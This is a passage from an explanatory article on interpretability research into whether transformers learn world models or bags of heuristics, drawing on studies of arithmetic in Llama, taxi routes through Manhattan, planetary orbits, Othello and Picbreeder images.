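These patterns can determine an answer exactly. If the result lies between 150 and 180 and ends in 8, it must be 158, 168 or 178. If another neuron detects a remainder of 2 after division by 3, only 158 is left. A full set of ranges and remainders would be as reliable as the schoolbook method for all the numbers it covers. The modular addition network also combines several repeating patterns, so it and Llama differ mainly in how completely their patterns cover the problems.

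Problems that Llama got wrong matched more of its rules, on average, than those it got right, but the matching neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of only 29 percentage points, from 95%, so the rules overlap and can partly substitute for each other. In Pythia, whose developers published versions from throughout its training, the rules accumulated gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

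Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or memorised answers. They add that the result may depend on how these models split numbers into tokens. Llama 3 receives 226 as one token, so its input lacks the separate digits that the schoolbook method needs. A model that receives one digit at a time might calculate differently.

### A street map from taxi routes

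Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested a case close to that of the two taxi drivers. They wrote each route through Manhattan as a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "N" or "SW". The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained a transformer with 89 million parameters on shortest routes, and two with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on shortest routes with some random variation and the other on random walks. Nearly 100% of the next turns the three models predicted were legal.

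A model's ability to produce legal turns is weak evidence that it has learned a map, because many different intersections allow the same turns. Vafa and colleagues therefore used two stricter tests. The first checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The second checks whether it accepts different continuations when the intersection or destination differs. The model trained on random walks did very well on the second test but passed the first only half the time. The other two models did badly on both.

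Detours exposed the same weakness. Replacing 1% of turns with the model's lowest-probability legal turn cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 66% for the model trained on shortest routes. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 51% of the time when 75% of its turns were replaced. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's routes, and it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate produced a much more accurate map, so random errors alone could not explain the result.

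Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal values of the same models and found a good map in the random-walk model. They could read 99.6% of intersections from these values with at least 90% accuracy. They could also edit the values to change the taxi's represented location to another intersection one turn from its destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model then made the correct turn in most cases. A separate "compass" represents the direction of the destination. Removing it left the turns legal but made distant destinations much harder to reach.

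The first two columns of scores in the table come from Vafa and colleagues, and the last comes from Beckmann and colleagues.

| Training routes | Treats the same situation alike | Tells different situations apart | Intersections read reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, with variation | 5% | 24% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99.6% |

Beckmann and colleagues argue that the random-walk model has learned the map but sometimes misidentifies the taxi's current intersection. Its 4,516 intersection features share a vector of 1,600 numbers, so they interfere with each other. When the signal for the true intersection is weak, the signal for another can exceed it, and the model chooses a turn that is legal at that intersection. Many of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections that allow the same turns have similar features. The signal is weakest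 when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and has at least 20 to go. These conditions hold at 0.1% of points on ordinary training routes, but at 5.4% in the tests Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map.

To test this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move. The share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours rose from 63% to 72%. The score for treating the same situation the same way rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The correction removed about two thirds of the failures on ordinary tests but only a quarter of those with detours, so losing track of its location may not be the model's only problem.

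Even with the reanalysis, the models trained on shortest routes have a sense of direction but no reliable map. A linear probe could read the taxi's position from one of them 92% of the time, yet edits based on that probe produced the expected turn in only about 20% of cases. Shortest routes contain far fewer wrong turns than random walks, so they give a network less chance to learn what lies off the efficient path. Othello networks show the same contrast. One trained on championship games predicted illegal moves 5% of the time and quickly failed when forced off its preferred moves, while one trained on random games played on almost perfectly.

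### Orbits without gravity

A network can also make correct predictions using a different theory of the same system. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). The researchers then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the gravitational force on each planet. This should have been easy to learn if the network's orbit predictions were based on gravity.

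The predicted forces were poor. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. A program that searches for formulas found a different one in each of five samples of solar systems. One of them was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

in which distance does not appear at all. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

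Part of this test is unfair to the network. A planet's orbit reveals very little about the planet's own mass, because gravity pulls a heavier planet more strongly, but the planet is also proportionally harder to move. The force depends on that mass, so the force cannot be calculated accurately from the orbit alone. But the missing mass does not explain why the formulas get the effect of distance wrong.

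A network also does not need forces to predict orbits. Kepler showed before Newton was born that planets move in ellipses, and a network can fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continue the curve. This method is general, even though it does not give the forces. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that small changes to the set-up determine whether a transformer learns this method or one based on forces.

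The first change was to the input. The 2025 network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, with nothing to indicate that token 3,000 lies next to token 3,001. A linear probe could recover the coordinates from its embedding only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that the network learned to tolerate its own small errors. With a long list of past positions, it learned to fit ellipses. With only the last two, it developed a representation of the gravitational force. A standard approximation for short time steps shows why two positions favour forces:

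next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, which leaves only the acceleration to work out. Every orbit in this experiment had the same central mass, so the task was easier than the 2025 task. Still, the length of the input changed what the network learned, with no increase in parameters.

Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello, and their result seems to contradict the earlier experiments. They trained transformers on small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. Transformers that had first learned to predict Othello moves were no more consistent in giving the same answer to games with the same board than those that had not (0.70 against 0.71). When other networks learned to output the board itself, they often got it wrong but in a way that left the same moves legal. The two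 sets of results are compatible if a network's internal representation of the board controls its predictions of moves, but the network doesn't rely on that representation when it learns something new.

### Disorderly representations

Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that a network can produce good output and still be badly organised inside. They compared tiny networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull, by calculating the colour of every point from its coordinates. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Others came from ordinary training on the finished pictures.

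The bred network and the trained network draw almost the same skull. In the bred network, changing a single parameter can open or close the mouth, while similar changes to the trained network distort the picture in ways that do not correspond to parts of a face. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured" because it handles one regularity in several separate places, and "entangled" because it mixes unrelated regularities together. They hypothesise that large models have the same problem and that it limits how well those models generalise.

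The networks that draw pictures, play Othello or predict orbits are all small, and each was trained on one narrow kind of data. A language model's training data describes the same city in maps, addresses and travel guides, which may favour a shared representation more than training on lists of turns does. Probes and other tests can also miss information that a network represents, as happened with the colours of Othello discs and the Manhattan map.

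Shortcuts do not prove a lack of understanding either, since people use them too. The psychologists Stevens and Coupe reported in 1978 that people tend to place Reno north-east of San Diego, when it is actually north-west, apparently because Nevada is east of California. People who make this mistake still have a useful mental map of the United States.

### Whether larger models rely less on shortcuts

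Vafa and colleagues tested several language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The models had to recognise when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements and when they allowed different ones. The table compares two pairs of models, each pair from the same family.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Treats the same situation alike | Tells different situations apart |
|---|---|---|---|
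| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 85% | 18% | 23% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 98% | 25% | 57% |
| Qwen 1.5, 72 billion | 88% | 21% | 56% |
| Qwen 1.5, 110 billion | 98% | 53% | 53% |

The larger model solved more puzzles in both families. The larger Llama was much better at telling situations apart, and the larger Qwen was much better at recognising identical ones, but neither clearly improved at both. Vafa and colleagues tested the models as released, so differences in training may have contributed. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

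In the arithmetic study, the 70-billion-parameter Llama had about nine times as many parameters as the 8-billion one, but it still used the same kinds of rules rather than a single procedure.

In Othello, even a small network can have a world model. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe could read the board from a network with only one layer. At the same width, that layer has about an eighth of the parameters of the original network's eight layers. Singh and colleagues report that the representation becomes stronger in deeper networks.

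Beckmann and colleagues also compared the 1.5-billion-parameter taxi model with a much narrower one that has the same number of layers and roughly 85 million parameters. Both had a reliable map, but the smaller model succeeded on 77.5% of detours and the larger one on 63.1%. The smaller model went through the training routes six times and the larger one only once, so this does not show that small networks are better.

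In experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues varied the width of a two-layer transformer while keeping the data the same. The embedding represented positions more accurately as the width grew to about 8, but further increases hardly helped. Using 128 tokens for the positions instead of 7,000 made a far greater difference.

The training objective also matters when model size is fixed. When the narrow taxi model also had to predict its own next internal state, probe accuracy in reading the connections between intersections rose from 82% to 95%. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained small transformers on artificial road networks to predict up to four moves ahead. This made internal states more similar for routes with the same destination and next position, but the models also learned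 illegal jumps between places that lead to the same point.

The most direct test of whether scale replaces shortcuts with general procedures would be to compare large language models of different sizes that had the same data and the same amount of training. None of these studies does this. The experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which only the larger models could solve new modular addition problems, comes closest. But a model could answer correctly by using either one procedure or a large enough set of rules, and finding out which it used would require examining the mechanism at each size.
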